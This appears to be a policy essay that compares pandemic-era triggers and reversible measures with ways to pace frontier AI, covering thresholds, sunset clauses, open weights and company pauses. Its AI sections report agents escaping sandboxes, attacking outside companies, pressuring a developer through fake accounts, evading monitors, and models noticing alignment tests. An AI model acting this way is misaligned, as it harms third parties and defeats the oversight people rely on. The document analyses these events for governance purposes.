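Finally, somebody has to check that the company ran the test properly and kept its promise. Most existing commitments are weakest on this check. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues find no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies write triggers into their own use of AI that automatically start stricter access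 controls, independent review or suspension. This would give a government some control even where it cannot bind the developer.

Laws are often vaguer about what evidence would change them. Kolt and colleagues note that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a system to its AI Act's list of high-risk uses, or to remove one. They do not consider this a defect in itself, since very detailed rules cannot anticipate every case. Their point about rules is fair, but a regulator with open-ended powers can still announce which test results would lead it to use them.

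People can also move a trigger once it becomes inconvenient. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine what they would have written in 2020, for example that developers should pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should pause now. This is a good test of whether people have become used to things that would once have alarmed them. But it also illustrates Amodei's worry, because someone writing in 2020 could not know that deception would first appear mostly in laboratory tests, in models too weak to do much with it. A developer could reasonably revise such a trigger, provided that it does so publicly, gives its reasons, and does not wait until the trigger is about to go off.

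### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic has a trigger for AI that accelerates AI research, since a company whose models help build their successors could advance AI faster than its safety work can keep up. The trigger is met when the pace of progress is double what it was before AI was speeding it up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

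In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised its threshold for this risk. The company judged that it had not yet met the new threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident" about this. On 5 November METR said that the models of mid-July might already have crossed it. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, and its policy counts either kind of evidence.

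It may seem odd to act on a capability that no model has yet shown, but with fast growth and slow preparation an observed trigger has to be set surprisingly low. Suppose safeguards must be ready when a capability reaches 100 on some scale, and the capability doubles every T months. If it takes L months to assess a model and P months to build the safeguards, the trigger should be no higher than

100 / 2^((L + P)/T).

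If the doubling time is four months, assessment takes four months (METR's review of the July models took nearly that long) and preparation takes six, the trigger has to be set at about 18% of the dangerous level. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler found for time horizons, the trigger has to drop to about 8%. At that point, anyone who looks only at current models sees less than a tenth of the dangerous level and thinks there is plenty of time. British officials also thought they had plenty of time on 2 March 2020, when they expected the peak in eight weeks.

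A low trigger can start safeguards too early. At four months per doubling, the capability would take about 15 months to rise from 8 to 100. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, it would take more than three and a half years, and the safeguards would be unnecessary for most of that time. A low trigger should therefore set off measures that people can tolerate for years.

A trigger based on expectations avoids some of this arithmetic but is harder to check. METR can test whether a model completes a task, but it has no comparable test of what Anthropic's managers expect. A company could delay announcing an expectation that would oblige it to do something expensive. Anthropic's statement was also not clearly against its interest, because a company about to sell shares has to warn investors about risks, and those investors may be pleased to hear that its progress is accelerating. Regulators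 could address part of the problem by having companies file forecasts every few months and comparing them with the results.

### Whether AI has enough testing capacity

In 2020 a shortage of tests made Britain's epidemic look smaller than it was. Testing AI requires skilled people who can examine a model before its release, in an environment it cannot escape. It does not require thousands of laboratories, because there are few frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

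There are few assessments of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR's first, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was a pilot covering one month at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By then companies had been publishing if-then commitments for more than two years.

The UK's AISI is one of the most experienced public testers of AI, but it too has had a test go wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access went beyond their task during a test of their hacking ability and took sustained action against real people. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened internet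 access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its work only around the beginning of October. The pause was right, but it reduced Britain's testing capacity just when the need for testing was clearest.

Outside reviewers also depend on the companies for access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They call the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November review, METR had much more data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything.

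Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public material made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

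Whether the low rating will hold for later models depends on why the risk is low. The risk may stay low as models improve if safeguards are working, but it is likely to rise if it is low only because the models cannot yet do much damage. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had already raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" in August, after its models attacked other organisations' systems during internal tests.

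### When the tests themselves get weaker

Waiting for evidence usually makes sense on the assumption that evidence improves. For Covid-19 it did, but some evidence about AI is getting worse.

Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use such evidence to tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI warned that monitorability might decline. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

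One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. In such cases, there is no written reasoning to monitor. AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, or closed environments for running software, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the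 most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Tests of behaviour have a related weakness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96 percent of cases. Many of those results may still be accurate, because a model can consider this without changing its behaviour, but nobody can easily tell which ones are wrong. In the worst case, a model would misbehave only when it did not suspect a test. If it misbehaved in a fifth of those cases, 100 tests would include only four in which it might misbehave, and there would be a 41 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the same model never suspected a test, 100 clean results would be practically impossible.

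Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being tested. Better training would mean that the risk had fallen, while greater awareness would mean that it had become harder to detect. For example, if the true rate of misbehaviour doubles while the share that tests reveal falls to a third of what it was, the measured rate drops by a third.

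Waiting has option value only if a government will know more later. Evidence about how people use AI and the harm it does will keep accumulating, so waiting can still make sense for risks like fraud. But a government that waits for clearer evidence of how models behave when nobody is watching may find in two years that the tests are less informative than they are now. It has a better chance of agreeing on a trigger for action while developers and outside testers still mostly trust the measurements, and it can then compare later results with today's.

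A trigger can also depend on how well the tests work. A developer could commit to treating a model as dangerous once testers can no longer show that it is not, as companies did with biological risks in 2025. But if tests keep getting weaker, this rule would eventually apply to every new model, including harmless ones, and developers would face enormous pressure to abandon it. A milder rule would take effect earlier and require less. For example, if monitors missed more than an agreed share of staged escapes, the developer would have to restrict what its agents can access until the monitors improved. Unlike ordinary triggers, this would give the company a commercial reason to pay for better monitoring.

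## Which pandemic measures could be undone

A trigger set low enough to allow time for preparation will sometimes prompt unnecessary action, so it matters whether that action can be undone. Governments in 2020 called nearly all their restrictions temporary, but a legally temporary measure can still do lasting damage. Officials may also have reasons to keep a measure that would do no further harm once lifted. A measure is fully reversible only if the law allows its withdrawal, those in charge withdraw it, and its effects then fade.

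### Testing, borders, schools and lockdowns

Extra testing capacity is easy to undo. A government needs no special power to open or close laboratories, and if the epidemic never comes, it loses little except money. That can be a lot of money. England's test and trace service spent about £13.5 billion in its first year, although most of that paid for mass testing after the virus was already widespread. Ministers also gave up the capacity readily, ending free testing for most people in England on 1 April 2022. Closing idle laboratories is an obvious way to save money, so the greater danger is that governments close them too soon.

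Border restrictions are also easy to change in law. Ministers amended England's travel regulations 57 times, according to Hallett, so often that prosecutors charged some people under versions no longer in force. Most of the economic effects fade once flights resume. Deciding to reopen is harder. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and kept the virus out so well that almost nobody had any immunity. Reopening would have let in the epidemic that the closure had prevented, so the border did not fully reopen until the end of July 2022, long after most people had been vaccinated. The government had a good way to end the closure only because other countries had developed vaccines. In the meantime it rationed places in quarantine hotels, and the High Court later found that this had wrongly kept some citizens from coming home.

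Schools can reopen within weeks if a government wants them to. Denmark brought its youngest pupils back on 15 April 2020, a month after closing, while Uganda kept most of its pupils out for nearly two years. Neither the law nor the virus, which spread in both countries, had much effect on how long schools stayed closed.

After a lockdown, people do not go back to normal as soon as the rules allow it. Construction work was legal throughout England's first lockdown, but Treasury analysis found that 56 percent of the industry's workers were still not working in May. To undo a lockdown, a government has to change people's expectations as well as the regulations.

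### What pupils lost

The evidence on lasting harm is best for schools. *A meta-analysis of students’ academic learning losses* (2025) combines 103 studies from 45 countries, with data from April 2020 to June 2022. On average, pupils had fallen behind by 0.20 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 0.12 to 0.28). A loss of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The losses were largest in mathematics and soon after schools first closed, but pupils were still behind more than two years into the pandemic.

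International tests give somewhat smaller figures. *COVID-19, school closures, and student learning outcomes* (Jakubowski, Gajderowicz and Patrinos, 2025) compared the latest results from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds, with the trend from earlier rounds. Mathematics scores were 0.14 standard deviations below the trend, or about seven months of learning. Patrinos (2025) used a test that pupils in 71 education systems took in 2023 and found an average loss of 0.11 standard deviations. Losses were larger where schools had closed for longer and reached 0.22 among some groups, including low performers, girls and linguistic minorities.

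The lower figure for 2023 may mean that pupils were catching up, though the tests and countries differ. *Learning Loss and Recovery from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review by Dela Cruz, Adona and colleagues for the Asian Development Bank, covers more studies from developing countries than from rich ones. It found that a year of closure was associated with a loss of 1.1 years of learning, because children forget old material as well as missing new material. After schools reopened, the loss fell to half a year. On this evidence, pupils recovered slightly more than half of the learning they had lost.

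None of these studies can fully separate the effects of closures from those of the rest of the pandemic, when pupils and teachers were also ill, frightened or bereaved. The evidence from Sweden, which kept schools open for younger children, is mixed. One study of Swedish primary pupils' reading found no loss, but the country's 15-year-olds scored about 20 points lower in mathematics in 2022 than their predecessors in 2018, a larger drop than the average among rich countries. The link between longer closures and larger losses is good evidence that closures did harm, though they probably did not cause all of the measured loss.

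British ministers spent less time on the decision to close schools than on some decisions that were easier to reverse. Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* describes how the inquiry contrasted the careful discussion of a possible London lockdown with the hasty decision of 18 March 2020 to close schools. Ministers had little evidence that closures would slow infections, and nobody formally assessed the effect on children. Closures probably helped, since R fell further in the lockdown that closed schools. But even a late assessment could have softened the later rules. Scotland exempted children under 12 from its limit of six people at a gathering, while England counted them to keep the rule simple.

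### Patients who stayed away

The slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" worked almost too well. Polling suggested 94 percent of the public had seen and understood it. The regulations let people leave home for medical care or to escape abuse, but the campaign hardly mentioned these exceptions. Simon Stevens, who ran the health service in England, feared that people with cancer or heart disease would put off getting help. On 25 April, a month after the lockdown started, his organisation began a campaign to encourage them to seek care again.

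In April 2020, urgent referrals for suspected cancer in England were about 60 percent lower than a year before. Camille Maringe and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2020 that delayed diagnoses would cause roughly 3,300 to 3,600 extra deaths from four types of cancer within five years. The number of people who had waited over a year for hospital treatment rose from about 1,600 in February 2020 to more than 436,000 in March 2021. The total waiting list kept growing until September 2023, more than two years after England lifted its last major restrictions.

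Lockdown caused only part of this. Hospitals also postponed operations because they needed the beds and staff for Covid-19 patients. According to The Independent's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* (2026), the inquiry found that the health service "only just coped" even with the restrictions. A larger epidemic would have left even less room for patients without Covid-19.

Confinement was also dangerous for some of the youngest children. In England, incidents of death or serious harm to babies under one were 31 percent more common between April and September 2020 than in the same months of 2019. This percentage is based on small numbers, and we cannot tell from it how many of the incidents the lockdown caused. The inquiry considered the risk foreseeable because reports from China and Italy had already described a rise in domestic abuse.

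### Whether officials underplayed the risks of the response

Besides questioning the timing of lockdowns, Wood and colleagues argue that officials exaggerated the risk from the virus and underplayed the risk from their own measures. The researchers worry most about the economic shock. People in England's poorest areas die years earlier than those in the richest, and the gap widened after the 2008 financial crisis. They calculate that this widening shortened lives by seven to nine weeks per person, or 9 to 12 million years across the UK.

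Wood and colleagues estimate how many years of life the Covid-19 measures could have saved. They subtract the recorded deaths from the half a million British deaths that Imperial College had projected with minimal mitigation, which leaves about 300,000. At ten years of life each, that is 3 million years. If the economic damage from the pandemic response resembled that of 2008, it would lead to the loss of three or four times as many years of life as the measures saved. Wood and colleagues also put the cost of the response at £1 trillion or more, which is over £300,000 per year of life saved. The British health service usually pays for a new drug only if it costs less than about £30,000 per year of life.

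The weakest part of the calculation is that it attributes the economic damage to the restrictions. Wood and colleagues accept that some of the damage would have happened under any response, but they do not say how much, and it could be most of it. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring American areas with different rules and found that visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, but legal restrictions explained only seven of those points. Most of the fall happened because customers were afraid and stayed away regardless of the rules.

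Another objection is that poverty after 2008 depended on how governments chose to spend money, and a different government could choose better. Wood and colleagues reply that what voters and parties have done is a better guide than what they might ideally do. That is fair, though Britain responded differently in 2020, when the state paid the wages of millions of people who could not work. The figure of 3 million years also leaves out patients with other illnesses who would have died if the epidemic had overwhelmed hospitals. Fong, Cook and Summers stressed this danger in their reply.

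The claim that the response caused more loss of life than it prevented is speculative. The complaint about how officials presented the risks is stronger and is supported by the inquiry's evidence. From 26 March 2020, meetings with the Prime Minister were supposed to discuss only data from a single official dashboard. Hallett found that this skewed decisions in the first months, because harms that are slow or hard to count, such as missed schooling and domestic abuse, were at times overlooked. Ministers saw a new death count every day but had no similar measure of the harm to children.

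### Entering without a way out

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had a strategy for ending the first lockdown when they imposed it. Scotland published a framework a month later, on 23 April, and Wales followed the next day. The UK government published its plan for England on 11 May.

The Scottish framework listed four kinds of harm: those caused directly by the virus, and those to other health care, society and the economy. Ministers still put the virus first. Kate Forbes, then finance secretary, told the inquiry that the other harms would be shorter if infections came down. She was partly right, since a shop can reopen sooner if the epidemic is small. But a pupil who has fallen months behind does not catch up just because infections have fallen, and Forbes accepted that earlier spending on technology for teaching might have reduced the damage.

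A plan for lifting restrictions also has to cover when to restore them. The Welsh plan of May 2020 listed indicators that would prompt ministers to consider restoring restrictions, and the advice behind the October lockdown in Wales was based partly on a breach of those indicators. The other governments had less guidance on when to restore restrictions, and none had planned properly for a second wave.

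### Circuit breakers and local lockdowns

A circuit breaker is a short lockdown with an end date announced in advance. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) records that on 21 September the advisers listed it first among the options for England, warning that infections might be doubling every seven days. They recommended it again three days later. Ministers instead chose earlier closing times for pubs and advice to work from home. Angela McLean, one of the advisers, later testified that "it felt like March all over again", according to The Independent's *Government repeating same mistakes led to Covid deaths, adviser tells inquiry*.

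A rough calculation shows how a two-week circuit breaker can delay an epidemic by three weeks. Suppose infections double every seven days without the lockdown and halve every 14 days during it. After two weeks, infections have halved instead of quadrupled, so they are at an eighth of the level they would otherwise have reached. That difference is three doublings, or three weeks of growth. After the lockdown, infections grow again at the old rate unless something else has changed.

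At that rate, a circuit breaker in late September would only have postponed the crisis from early November to late November. This supports the inquiry's view that the second English lockdown could have been shorter, because it would have started with far fewer infections. To avoid it altogether, ministers would have had to use the three weeks well, for example by improving contact tracing or keeping some stricter rules afterwards.

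Wales's two-week firebreak overlapped with a school holiday, so pupils missed little school. But infections soon rose again, and the country was back in lockdown before Christmas. Between August and December, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four UK nations. Civil Service World reports that Hallett blamed this on failed local restrictions and on lifting the rules too quickly.

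Northern Ireland's ministers fought over when to end four weeks of restrictions. They extended them by one week, let them lapse for a week, then brought them back for two more. East Devon Watch reproduces the inquiry's observation that the lapse coincided with a 25 percent rise in cases. That is only a correlation, and some of the rise had probably begun earlier, because a change in the rules usually took more than a week to show in confirmed cases. Still, the stop and start left businesses much less certain and gave the public three sets of rules in a month.

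Scotland relied more on local measures, which leave less to undo because most of the country is unaffected. When an outbreak began in Aberdeen in August 2020, the government closed the city's pubs and restaurants and let them reopen three weeks later. The inquiry credits such action with sparing Scotland a national lockdown that autumn, although more than two million people in the west and centre of the country spent three weeks under the strictest level of restrictions from late November. Local measures can also last for months. Leicester, which entered England's first local lockdown at the end of June, still had a ban on visiting other households in October.

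### Waiting during the Delta wave

The UK's four governments handled the exit from their last lockdowns better than earlier ones. The UK government's plan of February 2021 lifted England's restrictions in four steps at least five weeks apart, which allowed four weeks for the effect of each step to appear in the data and one week to give people notice of the next step. The Institute for Government (2021) saw signs that Johnson's government had learned from lifting the first two lockdowns badly.

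Then the Delta variant, which spread more easily, began to replace Alpha. The governments postponed planned relaxations, and England moved its final step from 21 June to 19 July. Keeping a rule for four more weeks is much easier than bringing it back after people have made plans. The delay also gave more people time to receive a second dose of vaccine. The benefits of a longer lockdown in the spring of 2020 would have been less certain, since nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive. The inquiry counts the delay as a lesson all four governments had learned.

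### The Danish mink

In November 2020, Denmark decided to kill all its mink, a measure that no later decision could reverse. The country was the world's second-largest producer of mink fur, after China. The virus had spread through its farms and back to people, and health officials feared that one mutated strain might weaken future vaccines. According to *Retlig vurdering af spørgsmålet om statsminister Mette Frederiksens ansvar i Minksagen* (Jensen, Rytter and Vestergaard, 2022), a legal assessment sent to parliament, a government committee led by the Prime Minister, Mette Frederiksen, made the decision on the evening of 3 November. It also offered farmers a bonus for killing their mink quickly. Frederiksen announced the decision the following afternoon.

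The government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy animals on farms outside the infected areas. Parliament appointed a commission, which found in 2022 that the food minister, Mogens Jensen, had learned of the missing legal authority on 5 November (The Local, 2022). He resigned two weeks after the decision. The commission called Frederiksen's statements at the press conference "grossly misleading" (The Independent) and found that her office's actions led to "clearly illegal instructions to authorities" (DW). The commission had no mandate to decide whether ministers had acted intentionally or recklessly. Frederiksen apologised to the farmers but defended the decision.

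Denmark's parliament passed the law needed for the mink cull more than a month after the cull began. By then farmers and the authorities had killed up to 17 million mink, Deseret News reports, at a cost to taxpayers of billions. The health ministry had already announced on 19 November that the feared strain had very probably died out.

The Danish government had a serious reason to act. It had been killing mink on and around infected farms since October, and the virus kept spreading. But it paid farmers to hurry, which left little time to correct a mistake. A few days of delay would have exposed the legal problem. Sweden, which had a much smaller industry, banned mink breeding for 2021 and let farmers keep their breeding animals.

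Denmark's later ban on keeping mink was temporary and easy to lift, but ending it at the start of 2023 could not restore the industry. Very few of the more than 1,000 farmers came back. They had taken compensation, and their animals, the result of generations of breeding, were gone.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep a restriction have to make the case for it. Otherwise, people who want the restriction to end have to win a vote or persuade a minister. Regular reports to parliament serve a similar purpose, because ministers have to explain every few weeks why they still need their powers.

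Most of the important provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 were set to expire after two years. Ministers could switch them off sooner and had to report to Parliament every two months. The House of Commons also voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers, but it had to keep or reject them all together. It renewed them in March 2021 by 484 votes to 76. Most of the remaining powers lapsed on schedule in March 2022.

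However, ministers imposed the lockdowns under a different law, the public health law of 1984, which had weaker safeguards than that Act. It sets no general time limit and often let regulations take effect before any vote. By early March 2022 the UK government had laid 582 sets of Covid-19 regulations before Parliament, 118 of them under this urgent procedure. In Scotland, ministers replaced some rules before the parliament could vote on them, and a few stayed in force indefinitely without further approval.

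Ministers chose not to use the Civil Contingencies Act, under which emergency regulations would have needed approval within seven days and renewal every 30. Hancock told the inquiry that the Act was unsuitable partly because a lockdown was likely to last longer than 30 days. Strict limits on one power can therefore lead ministers to use another. A sunset clause works best, then, if it covers every law that could authorise the same restriction.

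An expiry date can also end a measure at the wrong time. The regulations for England's second lockdown expired after four weeks, on 2 December 2020, just as Alpha was spreading in the south-east. The Institute for Government counts the brief exit from lockdown among the government's mistakes. An expiry date helps prevent restrictions from lasting through inertia, but someone still has to assess the epidemic before they lapse.

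Hallett recommends that regulations made under the urgent procedure normally expire within two months, and that ministers report to their legislatures every two months. She says such reports helped the Scottish Parliament hold its government to account. The UK government has broadly agreed with her recommendations.

### What was cheap to regret

If the virus had died out in March 2020, early testing capacity would have been the measure that wasted the least money. Another 10,000 tests a day in the eight weeks before Britain's lockdown, at an assumed £50 each, would have cost £28 million. In April 2020 the country's output was about a quarter lower than in February, a loss of over £40 billion in one month. Even if the lockdown caused only a tenth of that loss, the same amount would have paid for more than a hundred false alarms of this kind.

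Advice to stay at home with a cough, a few weeks of quarantine for travellers, the closure of Aberdeen's pubs and a two-week circuit breaker during a school holiday also did fairly little harm, because they were short. People lost income and time with each other, but most of the effects faded and governments could lift the rules without much difficulty.

The figures of Dela Cruz and colleagues allow an estimate of how much learning pupils lose while schools wait to reopen. If the lasting loss is proportional to the length of the closure, two weeks without school leave pupils about one week behind, and a year leaves them half a year behind. A government could reasonably close schools for two weeks on weak evidence in March 2020. To keep them closed until the summer, it needed to know much more about how much children spread the virus, and it had those two weeks to find out.

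## Which AI measures can be taken early and withdrawn later

Governments deciding when to regulate AI have a difficulty they did not have with school closures, because the technology becomes harder to control as people adopt it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

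Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma when he explains why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. The evidence dilemma is about what a government knows, and the Collingridge dilemma adds that the government's power to act shrinks while it learns. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices that are easy to correct. His advice applies to AI rules as well as to the technology, so each measure has to pass the same tests as pandemic restrictions: whether the law allows it to be withdrawn, whether those in charge will withdraw it, and whether its effects then fade.

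### From incident reports to licences

Governments can easily introduce a duty to report AI incidents early and withdraw it later, because it mainly takes staff time, lawmakers can repeal it, and few people would fight to keep it. As with Britain's testing laboratories, the greater danger is that a government drops it after a year with few incidents.

Staged release means giving a new model first to testers, then to selected customers, and then to everyone. The developer learns about the model while few people are exposed to it, and can stop at any stage. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes adding a stage before a company's own staff can use a model. The company would file a short fingerprint of the exact version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would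 start at 10 days and could rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early for a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or cancel the exception.

A company that delays a training run can start it whenever it chooses and use its chips for other work until then. New Zealand's ministers found it hard to reopen the border, but a company with rivals is more likely to end a delay too soon than too late.

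To limit capability growth, a government could cap the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, or keep new models out of AI research for some months. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, calculated from pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but that companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse, but could still be extremely capable.

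All these limits are legally easy to lift, but their effects may not wear off gradually. Ideas and unused computing power can accumulate while a limit is in force, and companies can use them all at once when it ends.

Licensing is probably the hardest of these measures to withdraw. Companies that have paid to meet the rules have a reason to defend them, because the rules keep out newcomers. If a government abolished licences after five years, the start-ups they had deterred would take time to form. A licence can also give false reassurance. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Approval would then depend on disputed judgements made under heavy commercial pressure, and companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. This is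 a better reason to make licences short and renewable than to have no check at all.

### Hosted models and published weights

People use a hosted model by sending requests to computers that its developer controls, so the developer can cut off everyone's access at once and restore it the same day if the alarm was false. Developers can also stop models that only their own staff use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

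Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model's weights, which are a file of numbers, can copy them, run the model offline, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the original and a court can order websites to stop offering it, but neither can remove the copies on private computers. Keeping weights private therefore has option value, because the developer can still publish them later but can't withdraw them once they are published. Arrow and Fisher made the same argument for leaving wild land undeveloped.

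Some benefits of open weights come from the same permanence. Researchers can study the model without asking permission, and no company can take it away from a hospital that relies on it. These benefits can justify an irreversible release if the model cannot do serious harm.

Withdrawing a hosted model also leaves some of its effects in place. Code that the model wrote stays in use, and rivals may have trained their own models on its answers (distillation). If thieves copied its weights, the model would be as hard to recall as a published one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group that forecasts AI development, describes American companies as far from secure against hackers working for governments. It also puts the American lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. If a Chinese developer published the weights of an equally capable model within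 that time, the capability would be available again even though the American model had been withdrawn.

### Dependence

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, and a business that uses one may be unable to stop immediately, even though in principle it can. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies would take years. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their report, which lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using these models. Companies chose them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

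Replacing a model is slow partly because businesses customise it. A business that has adapted a model to its own records and written software around it has to repeat that work with the replacement and test the result. Some of its staff may no longer know how to do the job without the model. The committee chairs want to restrict Chinese models, so when they say "years" they are giving a political warning rather than a measurement, but the problem is familiar from other software changes in large organisations.

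One proposal would bar Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure before dependence develops there. It would also build up American open models. That would reduce reliance on China, but a business can depend just as heavily on an American model, and nobody could recall its weights either.

Dependence affects hosted models too. A regulator can order a developer to switch one off, but if hospitals and banks use it every day, the sudden loss may do more harm than the fault that prompted the order. Regulators could keep a shutdown practical for longer by requiring essential services to have a second system and to practise switching to it.

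### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each temporarily stopped part of their work. The pauses were small trials of measures that can be reversed, although no government ordered them.

OpenAI first paused training in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). On 20 July it had discovered that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a sandbox and was attacking Hugging Face, another AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI also paused because tests had indicated the forthcoming Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities.

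OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August.

On 20 September, an agent again reached outside its test environment. OpenAI was testing how well the agent searched for information without internet access. The agent could still reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped running its most capable models, so it could neither train nor evaluate them. The pause did not cover weaker models.

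OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and having its own testers attack the system again. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models test the containment continually.

Both pauses were easy to undo because OpenAI alone controlled everything it needed to stop and restart. The July pause did not prevent another escape, which came about a month after OpenAI announced better security. In September the company improved on this by tying the restart to a repair instead of a number of days, but it judged for itself whether it had met the condition. An outside reviewer might have looked further. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

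### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, without an incident to prompt it, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

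As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the training delay was still in force in early December and that Amodei was prepared to extend it.

Hallett wanted governments to act at this stage, before the damage was visible. But outsiders find it hard to tell how much has stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement alone isn't enough to tell, but the independent evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to let into the company, with roughly an employee's access, might be able to find out.

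### Why six weeks may buy two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks it is slightly too low. The forecasters simulated AI research, with better models speeding up work on the next ones, and compared when AI reached certain milestones with and without the delay. The distribution of results is wide because the forecasters are very unsure how fast AI will speed up research.

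The delay has so little effect because the research goes on. Staff keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose that help would have made research 6 percent faster. The loss is then

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days.

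The 6 percent figure is invented, though it happens to match the published estimate, and the real simulation is more detailed. If progress depended more on large training runs and less on the discoveries made between them, the delay would be closer to the full six weeks.

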